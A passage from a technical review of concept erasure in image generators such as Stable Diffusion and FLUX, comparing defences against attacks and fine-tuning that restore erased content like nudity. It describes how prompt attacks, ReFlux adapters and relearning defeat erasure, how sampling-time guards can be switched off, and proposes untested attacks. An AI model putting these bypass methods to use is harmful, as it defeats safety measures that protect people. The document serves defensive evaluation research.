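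These results come from one paper, which tested three targets on one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five of its six authors also wrote the TINA+ paper, so largely the same people developed the attack that distinguishes VisualErase from competing methods. Independent replication would strengthen the evidence a lot, though the overlap doesn't make the comparison wrong.

The paper also includes no attack designed specifically against VisualErase, and no test of whether the concept returns after further training. One such attack could use inversion with a short neutral prompt, such as "a picture". The model learns the new target with the training pictures' own prompts and with an empty one, so the protection may not extend fully to other prompts. Another attack could optimise a learned word and the starting noise together, since each of the seven attacks searches for only one of these.

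### Guards that act during sampling

A guard leaves the original weights in place and steps in while the system generates an image. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, inspect the prompt's embedding before sampling starts. Their method represents the target concept as a direction, $\Delta e$, which is the embedding of the concept's name minus the embedding of an empty prompt. It then measures the cosine similarity $s$ between this direction and the prompt's embedding $e$, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

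$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - \beta)/\gamma}}, \qquad e' = e - \hat\rho\,\Delta e$$

The threshold $\beta$ depends on the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.02. If the score is at least 0.5, the guard subtracts the concept from the whole embedding; otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged. With a threshold of 0.10, for example, a prompt with a similarity of 0.14 scores 0.88 and loses 88% of the concept direction. A prompt with a similarity of 0.06 scores 0.12 and is left unchanged.

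The guard modifies the whole embedding to address the leakage between words that MACE demonstrated. When a prompt contains several target concepts, the guard computes one direction for all of them, because subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove the bird features they share twice.

The image model may still draw a concept that the prompt only implies. For example, it may draw trees when the prompt mentions a road. An optional second stage therefore runs a detector on the finished image. If the detector finds the concept, the system generates the image again from an embedding with more of the concept removed.

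With this second stage in place, NudeNet found one exposed body part in the images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, compared with 751 for the original model. Across ten everyday object classes, the erased object appeared for 2.0% of paraphrased prompts with the guard, compared with 10.0% for Receler and 13.8% for MACE. Because most harmless prompts do not trigger the guard, FID and CLIP scores after erasing 100 artists' styles were identical to the original model's.

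Without its second stage, Semantic Surgery let nudity through on 1.05% of 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 3.95% for MACE. However, Ring-A-Bell is close to the easiest attack for Semantic Surgery to detect, because Ring-A-Bell's concept vector points in nearly the same direction that Semantic Surgery measures. A prompt that pushes harder toward the concept therefore gets a higher detection score.

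Xiong and colleagues also report a success rate of 0% for UnlearnDiffAtk. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the search took the guard into account. Chin and colleagues found that an active safety mechanism can itself mislead a gradient search, so a fair test would run the search with and without the guard. The most dangerous prompts would have little similarity to $\Delta e$ but still make the unedited image model produce the concept. Text-free inversion would avoid the first stage, since an empty prompt contains no concept to subtract.

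SAFREE, an older guard of the same general kind, moves the embeddings of suspicious words away from directions associated with unsafe content and suppresses related features in the latent during sampling. It was much less robust in tests by other teams. Xiong and colleagues found that the same Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against it 55.8% of the time. In the seeds paper, SAFREE reduced the share of images with nudity from 85% to 36% without an attack, and its re-emergence rate was 31%.

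Two other guards check the image during generation. At certain steps, Concept Corrector predicts the finished image and, if the target concept appears in it, replaces the concept's features in the attention layers. IRECE, from the M-ErasureBench team, uses cross-attention to locate the concept in the image and then perturbs that part of the latent. Such guards can in principle work whatever input introduced the concept, which makes them a useful complement to Semantic Surgery. However, they may fail if they can't recognise the concept in a half-finished image.

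Weng and colleagues report that IRECE lowers the success rate of inverted noise by up to 40% when the attacker has the erased model. The rates were above 90% without IRECE, so more than half of the attempts would still succeed even with the largest reduction.

These defences act during sampling, so someone who has the weights and runs the code can easily switch them off. With Semantic Surgery, deleting one subtraction between the text encoder and the image model restores the original model. Switching off SAFREE or Concept Corrector also restores the original model when they protect an unedited one. IRECE is a partial exception because developers can add it to a model from which they have already erased concepts. Someone who switches it off must then still overcome whatever protection the edited weights provide.

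On a hosted service, users can't remove the guard. Its advantages over editing the weights are that the provider can add a new target concept without training and use the scores to flag suspicious prompts.

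## Erasure and attack in flow-matching models

Most of the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, a model family from Black Forest Labs, work differently enough that erasure methods and attacks don't run on them without adaptation. Nearly all of the research on these newer models uses FLUX.1-dev, whose weights are openly available.

### From noise to velocity

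Flow-matching models learn to move along a path between noise and an image. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use rectified flow, in which the path is a straight line. With $x_0$ for the clean latent, $\epsilon$ for the noise, and $t$ running from 0 at the image to 1 at the noise, a partly noised latent is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The velocity along this line is constant, $\epsilon - x_0$, and training minimises

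$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, c, t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2$$

To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. If the image value is 0.4 and the noise value is 1.0, the velocity is 0.6, and one full step back from 1.0 gives 0.4. In practice, many images could correspond to the same noise, so early predictions average over them and the sampler takes more steps, commonly 28 for FLUX.1-dev.

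ESD's target keeps its form in flow-matching models, with velocity predictions in place of noise predictions. This is because rearranging the equations gives $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v$, so the difference between two noise predictions for the same latent is $1-t$ times the difference between the two velocity predictions.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) left ESD out of its FLUX tests on the grounds that ESD is incompatible with flow matching. But *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESD's own code now supports FLUX.

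### Text and image in the same attention layers

The architecture causes more trouble. Stable Diffusion 1.4 brings in the prompt through separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. FLUX's transformer joins text tokens and image patches into one sequence and lets them attend to one another. In the first 19 blocks, text and image have their own query, key and value matrices; the other 38 process the joined sequence as a single stream. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a transformer that handles text and image together.

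FLUX.1-dev has two text encoders. CLIP produces a coarse summary of the prompt, which is fed into the model along with the time step. T5, a language model trained only on text, encodes the detailed wording as vectors that join the image patches in the attention layers.

UCE, MACE and ESD-x all edit cross-attention, so each needs a substitute target in FLUX. The nearest equivalents are the text-side matrices of the first 19 blocks. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied ESD and concept ablation to the query and key matrices because they found the value matrices numerically unstable to train. Tae and colleagues ported only MACE's closed-form stage, because the rest depends on a separate image-segmentation tool. In the MACE paper's celebrity test, that stage alone left most faces recognisable, so a poor result for "MACE" on FLUX is weak evidence about the complete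 method.

Attacks and defences that work through CLIP also lose much of their effect. Jiang and colleagues report that optimising the CLIP embedding hardly changes FLUX's output. If so, a defence like TEA or AdvUnlearn would probably have to train T5 as well, which is a much larger task.

Jiang and colleagues also computed Ring-A-Bell's concept vector for nudity with both CLIP and T5, and looked up the words closest to it. These were words for nudity with CLIP, but "matter", "taking" and "according" with T5. The researchers conclude that T5 represents whole sentences rather than individual words, so Ring-A-Bell can't transfer directly. The test doesn't quite prove this, because Ring-A-Bell compares the embeddings of whole prompts, not single words.

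### EraseAnything

According to Jiang and colleagues, EraseAnything (2025) was the first erasure method designed for FLUX. It trains LoRA adapters in the joint attention blocks, alternating between two levels of training. One level suppresses the target concept and includes a regularisation term on attention. The other protects unrelated concepts with a contrastive loss that compares their representations with the target's.

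The attention term makes sense even without cross-attention, because each image patch still assigns a weight to each word. When FLUX draws "soccer", the patches that become the ball attend strongly to that word. After erasure with EraseAnything, this attention largely disappears and the ball is gone from the image.

The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet counted in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the results in the last row for *Differential Vector Erasure* and took the others from the EraseAnything paper.

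| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Exposed body parts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 30.87 | 21.32 |
| ESD | 506 | 28.44 | 23.08 |
| Concept ablation | 344 | 29.05 | 22.66 |
| MACE | 256 | 29.52 | 24.15 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 30.24 | 21.75 |
| UCE | 173 | 24.56 | 30.71 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 146 | 30.04 | 21.70 |

The ported methods either erased little, like ESD, or damaged the model, like UCE. EraseAnything did much better on both counts, but later teams found it less reliable on objects. In the Differential Vector Erasure team's test, a classifier recognised a church in 70% of the original model's images and in 80% after EraseAnything was used to erase churches. With 20 images per object, that difference is only two images, but EraseAnything clearly failed to erase churches.

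### Correcting the velocity during sampling

Differential Vector Erasure leaves the weights alone and changes the velocity at each sampling step. The developer names a target concept and an anchor, such as "church" and "building". The method uses the velocity that points from noise towards the image, $u = -v$, and computes it for both words at the current latent. The difference gives a direction away from the target:

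$$\Delta u = u_{\text{anchor}} - u_{\text{target}}, \qquad s = \frac{u_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta u}{\lVert \Delta u\rVert}$$

The score $s$ measures how far the velocity for the user's prompt points in this direction. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, which is zero or negative, the method adds a correction:

$$u' = u_{\text{user}} + \gamma\,(\tau - s)\,\frac{\Delta u}{\lVert \Delta u\rVert}$$

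For example, suppose the velocity is (−1, 2) for "church" and (1, 2) for "building", so the safe direction is (1, 0). A prompt for a church on a hill gives a velocity of (−0.9, 3) and a score of −0.9. With $\tau = -0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the correction is 0.8 and the result is (−0.1, 3). With $\gamma = 3$, the result is (1.5, 3), which points towards an ordinary building. A prompt for an apple gives a velocity of (0.05, 4) and a score of 0.05, so its velocity stays unchanged.

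The threshold limits the loss of prompt alignment and image quality. When the team applied the correction at every step regardless of the score, NudeNet counted only 22 body parts, but the CLIP score fell to 24.83 and FID rose to 41.54. The method also triples the time per image, from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds, because the model computes three velocities per step. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps cuts the time to 8.56 seconds but raises the body-part count from 146 to 212.

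Across twelve object classes, the classifier recognised the erased object in 3.3% of images, compared with 26.3% for ESD and 28.8% for EraseAnything. The results for painting styles are much less informative, because the classifier rarely recognised Van Gogh's style even before erasure. It never ranked him first for the original FLUX, and put him in its top three for only 12% of images.

The team tested the method with attack prompts from existing collections. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts.

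| Prompts | Original FLUX | ESD | EraseAnything | Differential Vector Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, no attack | 8.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.8 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | 97.9 | 61.1 | 58.9 | 5.3 |
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 tokens | 95.8 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 9.5 |
| P4D | 72.8 | 47.7 | 40.4 | 17.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 43.0 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 9.9 |

On every prompt set, including the plain prompts, the model erased with ESD still produced between half and two thirds as much of the erased content as the original model. The attack prompts therefore seem to request the content more explicitly rather than bypass this particular erasure. Prompts found with CLIP can also work very well on FLUX, regardless of how T5 encodes single words.

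Differential Vector Erasure did best on every set, but nobody searched for prompts that would defeat it. An attack adapted to it would look for a prompt that makes the model draw the concept while keeping the score above the threshold. Anyone who runs the model can also leave out the correction, as with other guards applied during sampling.

### A closed-form edit with exact preservation

Double Projections starts from UCE's least-squares problem. UCE balances erasing against preserving, so preserved concepts can drift when they overlap with the target. Double Projections instead requires the edit to have no effect on them at all. It first projects the target embedding $c$ onto a space spanned by safe concepts, which gives a substitute $c^*$. Then it changes the matrix by

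$$\Delta W = \frac{W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\,c_\perp^{T}}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert^2}$$

where $c_\perp$ is the part of $c$ at right angles to every preserved embedding. (The method can't erase a target that lies entirely within the span of the preserved concepts, because $c_\perp$ is then zero.)

With the earlier matrix (0.8, 0.3) and target (1, 0), a preserved word at (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the target and has an output of 0.72. Here $c_\perp$ is (0.64, −0.48), and lowering the target's output from 0.8 to 0.2 gives the new matrix (0.2, 0.75). The preserved word's output is still 0.72.

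On FLUX, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues apply the edit to the encoders' embedding layers, which takes seconds. Averaged over ten object classes, the classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, compared with 23.9% after UCE. For churches, it fell from 99% to 12% with Double Projections and to 63% with UCE. Accuracy on the other classes dropped by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for UCE. (The paper's text gives UCE's drop as 23.9%, apparently by copying the figure for erased objects.)

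These results are for plain prompts, and the main experiments include no attack. The preservation guarantee could help an attacker, because every combination of preserved embeddings also keeps its old output. In the example, scaling up the preserved word's embedding by 11%, to (0.67, 0.89), gives 0.8, the target's old output. Whether a real prompt can exploit this depends on whether preserved concepts can be combined into the target, as "building", "steeple" and "altar" might be combined to produce a church.

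### What ReFlux brought back

Jiang and colleagues compared attention maps from several erased FLUX models and found that in all of them, the image patches no longer attended to the target word. Their attack, ReFlux, trains small adapters to restore that attention.

Simply maximising attention to the concept word distorts the image, because the scores behind the attention weights grow too large. The weights come from a softmax and never quite reach 1, so maximising them keeps raising the scores. With two tokens, a score gap of 3 already gives one of them 95% of the attention, and a gap of 7 gives it 99.9%. ReFlux therefore penalises large attention values and very concentrated attention. A second loss reverses the sign of ESD's loss to move the velocity towards the concept, and a third keeps the rest of the picture stable.

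The attacker needs the erased model's weights and enough computing power for training, which is done only once per concept. The adapters take up only 3.57 MB. In a test on celebrities erased with EraseAnything, a recogniser identified 67.1% when the attack used only the velocity loss and 92.4% when it used all three losses.

For nudity, the team used 109 I2P prompts and NudeNet. The table gives success rates in per cent. Reason2Attack uses a language model to write prompts. Its code was unavailable, so Jiang and colleagues rebuilt it from its paper. ConceptPrune removes neurons that respond to the target.

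| Model | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Reason2Attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 44.04 | 40.36 | 67.88 | 100 | 100 |
| ESD, $\eta = 1$ | 21.10 | 11.01 | 59.63 | 76.14 | 86.24 |
| ESD, $\eta = 3$ | 14.67 | 18.34 | 56.88 | 70.64 | 89.91 |
| Concept ablation | 32.11 | 27.50 | 73.39 | 85.32 | 87.16 |
| EraseAnything | 29.35 | 29.35 | 71.55 | 82.57 | 88.99 |
| MACE | 30.27 | 32.11 | 60.55 | 79.81 | 85.32 |
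| EAP | 44.04 | 35.77 | 69.72 | 98.16 | 99.08 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09 | 11.92 | 40.36 | 64.22 | 72.47 |

ReFlux did best against every erased model. But it also raised the original model's rate from 44% to 100%, so besides undoing erasure, it makes the model draw nudity where the prompt only hints at it. EAP had erased nothing by this measure, so its 99% rate isn't evidence that erasure was undone.

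Jiang and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress only surface signals and leave the concept in the model. The small size of the adapters supports this, because they mostly change how text steers the image and leave nearly all of the image-generating parts of the model unchanged. However, as with learned words, the training could be reteaching the concept, and there is no control with concepts the original model had never learned.

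Among the other attacks in the table, Ring-A-Bell barely helped, unlike the ready-made Ring-A-Bell prompts in the Differential Vector Erasure test, so it doesn't always fail on FLUX. Reason2Attack's prompts, which anyone could type, succeeded in more than half of cases on every erased model except ConceptPrune.

### Prompt attacks ported to FLUX

In September 2026 Tae and colleagues ran the attacks P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell against six erased versions of FLUX.1-dev. They adapted the first two to search for tokens in T5's input and to match velocities instead of noise. For Ring-A-Bell they reused prompts found with Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder. They generated three images for each of 95 nudity prompts and counted only NudeNet's five most explicit categories. By this strict standard, the original FLUX.1-dev produced nudity in 19.65% of images.

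| Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.51 | 0.00 | 13.33 | 9.82 |
| EraseAnything | 10.18 | 23.86 | 23.16 | 18.60 |
| Concept ablation | 18.60 | 23.86 | 17.19 | 39.30 |
| EAP | 1.75 | 10.18 | 3.16 | 10.88 |
| ConceptPrune | 9.47 | 24.21 | 16.84 | 29.12 |
| MACE, first stage | 2.11 | 13.33 | 3.51 | 14.74 |

Two attacks scored below the plain prompts. Against concept ablation, P4D fell short by only four images out of 285, which could be chance. UnlearnDiffAtk's result on ESD is stranger, since the plain prompts produced nudity in ten images and the attacked prompts in none.

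The 0% can't be the model's true vulnerability, because an attacker could leave out the added tokens and still get 3.51%. The search probably found tokens that spoiled the prompt. Jiang and colleagues saw UnlearnDiffAtk produce collapsed, distorted images on FLUX. They add that NudeNet often flagged such images anyway, which probably inflated their own 71 to 76% for ESD. Tae and colleagues' stricter count may have removed these false alarms, though the two teams also used different prompts and different ports.

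The port may not be the only reason for UnlearnDiffAtk's low scores. Tae and colleagues ran the attack's official code on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and for some models it still scored below the no-attack rate. For concept ablation, the rate was 10.53% without the attack and 0% with it. When they counted all nine NudeNet categories, which include bare armpits and feet, the same attack scored 46.67%. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the low figures on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

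Other results from the same team cast doubt on whether the 0% shows robustness. P4D and Ring-A-Bell both produced more nudity from that ESD model than plain prompts did, and the team's own attack, which trains the weights further, reached 33.33%. Prompt attacks also worked well at restoring Picasso's style after EraseAnything had erased it. The classifier ranked Picasso in its top three for 12% of images without an attack, 50% with P4D, 60% with Ring-A-Bell and 68% with UnlearnDiffAtk.

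The baseline figures need checking. ReFlux scored 3.51% on the ESD model here, no better than using no attack, compared with 86 to 90% in its own team's tests. In the violence table, 17 of the 24 results for the older attacks on FLUX are within 0.05 percentage points of the nudity results under the looser count, although the prompts and detectors were different. Tae and colleagues don't explain the match. A low score from a ported attack should be treated as a sign of safety only after the port has succeeded on a FLUX model known to be weak.

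## Whether erasure survives further training

People often fine-tune an image generator to teach it a new product, face or drawing style. This can unintentionally bring back an erased concept, even when the new images don't show it. Others may restore the concept deliberately by training the model on pictures of it.

According to *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), the accidental return of erased concepts affects both companies that sell fine-tuning as a service without releasing their weights and ordinary users who adapt a model for harmless purposes. A hosted model can therefore lose its erasure even when no one attacks it.

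### How harmless training can restore a concept

Erasure often leaves the layers that draw the concept almost unchanged and alters only their input. In the earlier two-number example, UCE changed the matrix from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.3), so the target phrase at (1, 0) gave 0.2 instead of 0.8. Suppose a user fine-tunes the model on two harmless words. The first has the embedding (0, 1), and its pictures require an output of 0.3. The second has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and its pictures require 0.72, which the original model produced before the edit lowered it to 0.36.

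Only one matrix fits both words, and it is the original (0.8, 0.3). The target phrase gives 0.8 again, although no training picture showed a Van Gogh. The edit had damaged the output for the second word, and repairing that damage undid the erasure. If the second word had been at (0, 0.5), training on it would not have changed the first weight, and the erasure would have survived.

Similar results exist for image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers forget particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples was around 50% after unlearning and rose to nearly 100% when they fine-tuned the models on the retained examples alone. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* offers the explanation that many unlearning methods mainly disturb the match between a network's last-layer features and the classifier applied to them. A small change to the weights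 could restore that match.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, look for a proof in a linear diffusion model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy image by one matrix. They derive a lower bound on the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in the erased directions $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}} \nabla \mathcal{L}_t\rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

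Here $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the component in those directions, $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures how much the fine-tuning gradients' directions overlap with the erased ones. The team concludes that with any overlap, the erased concept will inevitably return, at least partly.

The theorem's bound doesn't establish that, and the experiments are much better evidence. The paper defines $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap, so a single fine-tuning direction without overlap makes it zero. A gradient in the erased directions also needn't bring the concept back. If the training images contain nothing in those directions, the best linear model learns to remove anything there as noise.

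### Seven methods before and after fine-tuning

Suriyakumar and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps. The seven included SDD, which trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and SHS, which, like SalUn, retrains the weights most closely tied to the concept.

The fine-tuning images came from the same domain as the erased concept but excluded it. After erasing 100 celebrities, the team trained on 250 images of ten others. For the three erased objects (automobiles, ships and birds), it used 40 images of things such as trout, bees and roses. For Iron Man, it used other fictional characters. For unsafe content, it used I2P prompts that the Q16 classifier had never flagged. The table shows how often, in per cent, a detector found the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

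| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
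| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of celebrities. ESD's rate afterward was 95.0%, close to the 96.48% that the MACE team had measured for the original model on the same task. Some other results are weaker evidence than they seem, because SalUn had hardly erased the objects before fine-tuning, and neither SalUn nor UCE had reduced unsafe content much. The paper reports that concepts erased with MACE returned modestly on all four tasks, but MACE's rate for objects fell.

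Erased concepts can return after much less training. When MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, the model began to generate them again after only 20 steps. Erasing more concepts at once made the return worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

The team calls the training images "seemingly unrelated", which understates their connection to the erased concepts in the celebrity test. Portraits of ten famous people exercise much of what the model needs to draw a hundred others, and the two-number example suggests that this kind of overlap is what brings erased concepts back.

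Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models occasionally drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile in response to "airplane". This happened on average for at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts with any method.

UCE held up best, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights and trained only small adapters for the other methods. They suspect that UCE lasts because it maps the concept's name directly to a more general term, so training on other names may barely change that mapping. Learned words still brought erased objects back in UCE models, so UCE had not removed them, though harmless training seems not to restore them by the same route.

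### Golf balls, Van Gogh and nudity

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, used a longer series of training sets. To test a model from which the concept "golf ball" had been erased, they chose ten related concepts, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 images of each with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that showed a golf ball. They then trained the model on the ten sets in turn, with eight passes through each.

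The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, before and after all ten sets. The original model scored 98% for both golf balls and Van Gogh, and 95% for nudity.

| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 8 → 44 | 24 → 73 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | 15 → 70 | – |
| SPM | 29 → 53 | 73 → 75 | 72 → 73 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 31 → 53 | – |
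| MACE | 0 → 15 | – | 16 → 70 |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 61 |

These results broadly agree with those of Suriyakumar and colleagues. ESD and SalUn lost much of their effect, while UCE and MACE mostly kept golf balls erased. Receler did even better on golf balls and Van Gogh, but not on nudity.

The paper nevertheless counts Receler's nudity result as no revival. It treats a concept as revived only if the classifier recognises it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's. Receler produced nudity in 61% of test images but passed because its CLIP score stayed at 0.28, below the 0.30 needed to count as revival. MACE passed for the same reason at 70%. The classifier's rate is more relevant for a safety test.

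It is also unclear how similar the training images were to the erased concepts when those concepts first returned. Golf balls erased with ESD had reached 34% after four sets of training images, but the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes training as starting with the concepts least similar to the target in one passage and with the most similar in another. The order matters because a return caused by piano keyboards would be far more surprising than one caused by golf clubs.

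*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (April 2026), a follow-up, confirms that ESD-u is weak. After ESD-u had erased golf balls, fine-tuning on just 50 images brought them back. ESD-x was about four times as robust. The paper attributes this to where each method makes its changes, since ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u edits. Receler was again the strongest. The results don't show whether UCE's durability replicates, because the UCE model still drew golf balls in 80% of cases before any fine-tuning.

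### Training the concept back on purpose

UCE loses its durability when the training pictures show the target. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh's style erased. The researchers kept each erased model's weights fixed and trained small added adapters on Van Gogh pictures that the original model had generated. After 100 training steps with one picture each, a detector found the style in 81.5 to 98.5% of images from ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. For CeFlune, the rate rose from 1% to 100%.

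AdvUnlearn was the exception, at 27.5%. All the adapters in this test were in the U-Net, so if the researchers used AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version, the adapters relied on an encoder that no longer represented Van Gogh in the usual way.

Concept Score Relearning, which Tae and colleagues introduced in September 2026, assumes more access. The attacker has the erased weights, the original model and the name of the target concept, but needs no outside pictures and doesn't have to know the erasure method. The original model generates pictures of the concept. The attack then trains the erased model to shift its predictions in the same direction that the concept's name shifts the original model's. This is ESD's target with the sign reversed. In the one-number example, the Van Gogh prediction would move from −0.4 back to 0.8 or beyond.

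The same procedure works with noise predictions in Stable Diffusion and velocity predictions in FLUX. The table gives the strict nudity rates as percentages.

| Erasure method | FLUX.1-dev, erased | FLUX.1-dev, retrained | SD 1.4, erased | SD 1.4, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.51 | 33.33 | 0.70 | 35.79 |
| EraseAnything | 10.18 | 52.63 | 12.98 | 59.30 |
| Concept ablation | 18.60 | 53.33 | 10.53 | 38.25 |
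| EAP | 1.75 | 53.68 | 1.75 | 33.33 |
| ConceptPrune | 9.47 | 51.58 | 23.86 | 55.09 |
| MACE | 2.11 | 58.25 | 1.75 | 20.00 |
| Average | 7.60 | 50.47 | 8.60 | 40.29 |

On FLUX, the retrained models produce nudity in 50.47% of images on average, about two and a half times the unedited model's 19.65% by the same standard. The attack therefore amplifies the concept as well as restoring it, much as ReFlux did. Running the attack on the original model too would show how much of the 50.47% comes from undoing the erasure.

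It also restored other concepts. A classifier ranked Picasso among its top three artists for 73.33% of FLUX images and 85.33% of Stable Diffusion images, averaged over three erasure methods. For Van Gogh, the averages were 22.00% and 48.67%. People who compared the outputs for violence, styles and other concepts rated how well each method brought the concept back. Concept Score Relearning scored 4.62 out of 5 and ReFlux 4.52. This near-tie makes ReFlux's very low nudity scores in the same paper look even less representative.

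### What relearning reveals about the erased model

Like P4D, Concept Score Relearning needs the original model, which can already generate the concept when prompted. It would therefore be useful only for testing what remains of the concept after erasure.

Concept Score Relearning is an imprecise test of whether an erased concept remains in a model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that a test of unlearning should put as little information as possible into the model, because it may otherwise teach the model what it is meant to detect. Concept Score Relearning supplies both pictures of the concept and the original model's predictions for them. When Tae and colleagues replaced those pictures with unrelated ones, the nudity rate for ESD on FLUX fell from 38.25% to 2.81%, no higher than without an attack.

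The attack's speed is somewhat better evidence. The update takes about 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 minutes on FLUX, which suggests that the model has little to learn. Running the same update on a model that had never learned the concept, as a control, would show whether relearning is faster than learning it for the first time.

By the same principle, harmless fine-tuning is a much stronger test, because the training images contain no golf balls or erased celebrities. When celebrities erased with ESD return after training on ten other people, the information about their faces must have remained in the weights. A concept's failure to return is harder to interpret, because the concept may be gone or, as with UCE, it may still be in the weights and the training didn't restore it.

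### Erasure designed to resist fine-tuning

Some methods simulate fine-tuning while they erase, much as adversarial training simulates prompt attacks. ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, approximates the weights that a user will reach by fine-tuning and trains the model so that those weights are safe too. The approximation uses a Moreau envelope, which balances the fine-tuning loss against the distance from the starting weights $\theta$:

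$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \ell_{\text{ft}}(\phi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \phi - \theta\rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ lets the weights move further, which represents more fine-tuning. With this form, estimating the effect of $\theta$ on the result takes less computation than tracing it back through every training step.

In a model with a single weight $\phi$, the erased concept might return if that weight rises above 0.4. Training on the user's data, with loss $(\phi - 1)^2$, pulls the weight towards 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model erased to 0 ends up at 0.5, so the concept returns. If the developer starts it at −0.2, it ends up at 0.4, just low enough to keep the concept erased. With more training, at $\lambda = 1$, the same model reaches 0.6 and the concept returns. Protection against one amount of training can fail against more, which is why ResAlign also trains on many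 simulated combinations of data and settings.

Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign stays safe after fine-tuning more consistently than earlier methods across a range of datasets and training set-ups, while still generating harmless content well. They had found that earlier methods mostly failed even when the fine-tuning data was entirely benign, so ResAlign directly addresses the problem of erased concepts returning by accident.

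*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) focuses on deliberate relearning. Harmless concepts left in the model, such as skin, make it easier to relearn a related erased one, such as nudity. The paper adds a training objective that links the two, so that fine-tuning on the erased concept makes the related harmless ones "self-destruct". Without such fine-tuning, the model should behave like any other erased model. Researchers can add this objective to most existing erasure methods, and the paper tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. An attacker might add ordinary pictures of skin to the training set to repair that concept too, so a fair test should include this attack.

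*GIFT* (2025) likewise aims to immunise diffusion models against malicious fine-tuning while preserving safe concepts. For classifiers, Siddiqui and colleagues propose regularising the weights during unlearning so that the unlearning resists tampering.

A method's resistance to adversarial prompts doesn't show whether its erasure survives further training. The published attacks on AEGIS, on learned pruning and on models trained with Adaptive Noise Sampling all search for prompts. VisualErase has also been tested against learned words and chosen starting noise, but not against further training. AEGIS most needs such a test because it deliberately keeps the erased weights close to the original ones, so fine-tuning may not have to change them as much to restore the concept.

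### Filtering the training data instead

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a paper on language models, takes as its ideal an unlearned model that does not recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on benign data. A model that never saw a concept has nothing for such training to revive, so filtering the training data should come closer to that ideal than editing a model that has already learned the concept.

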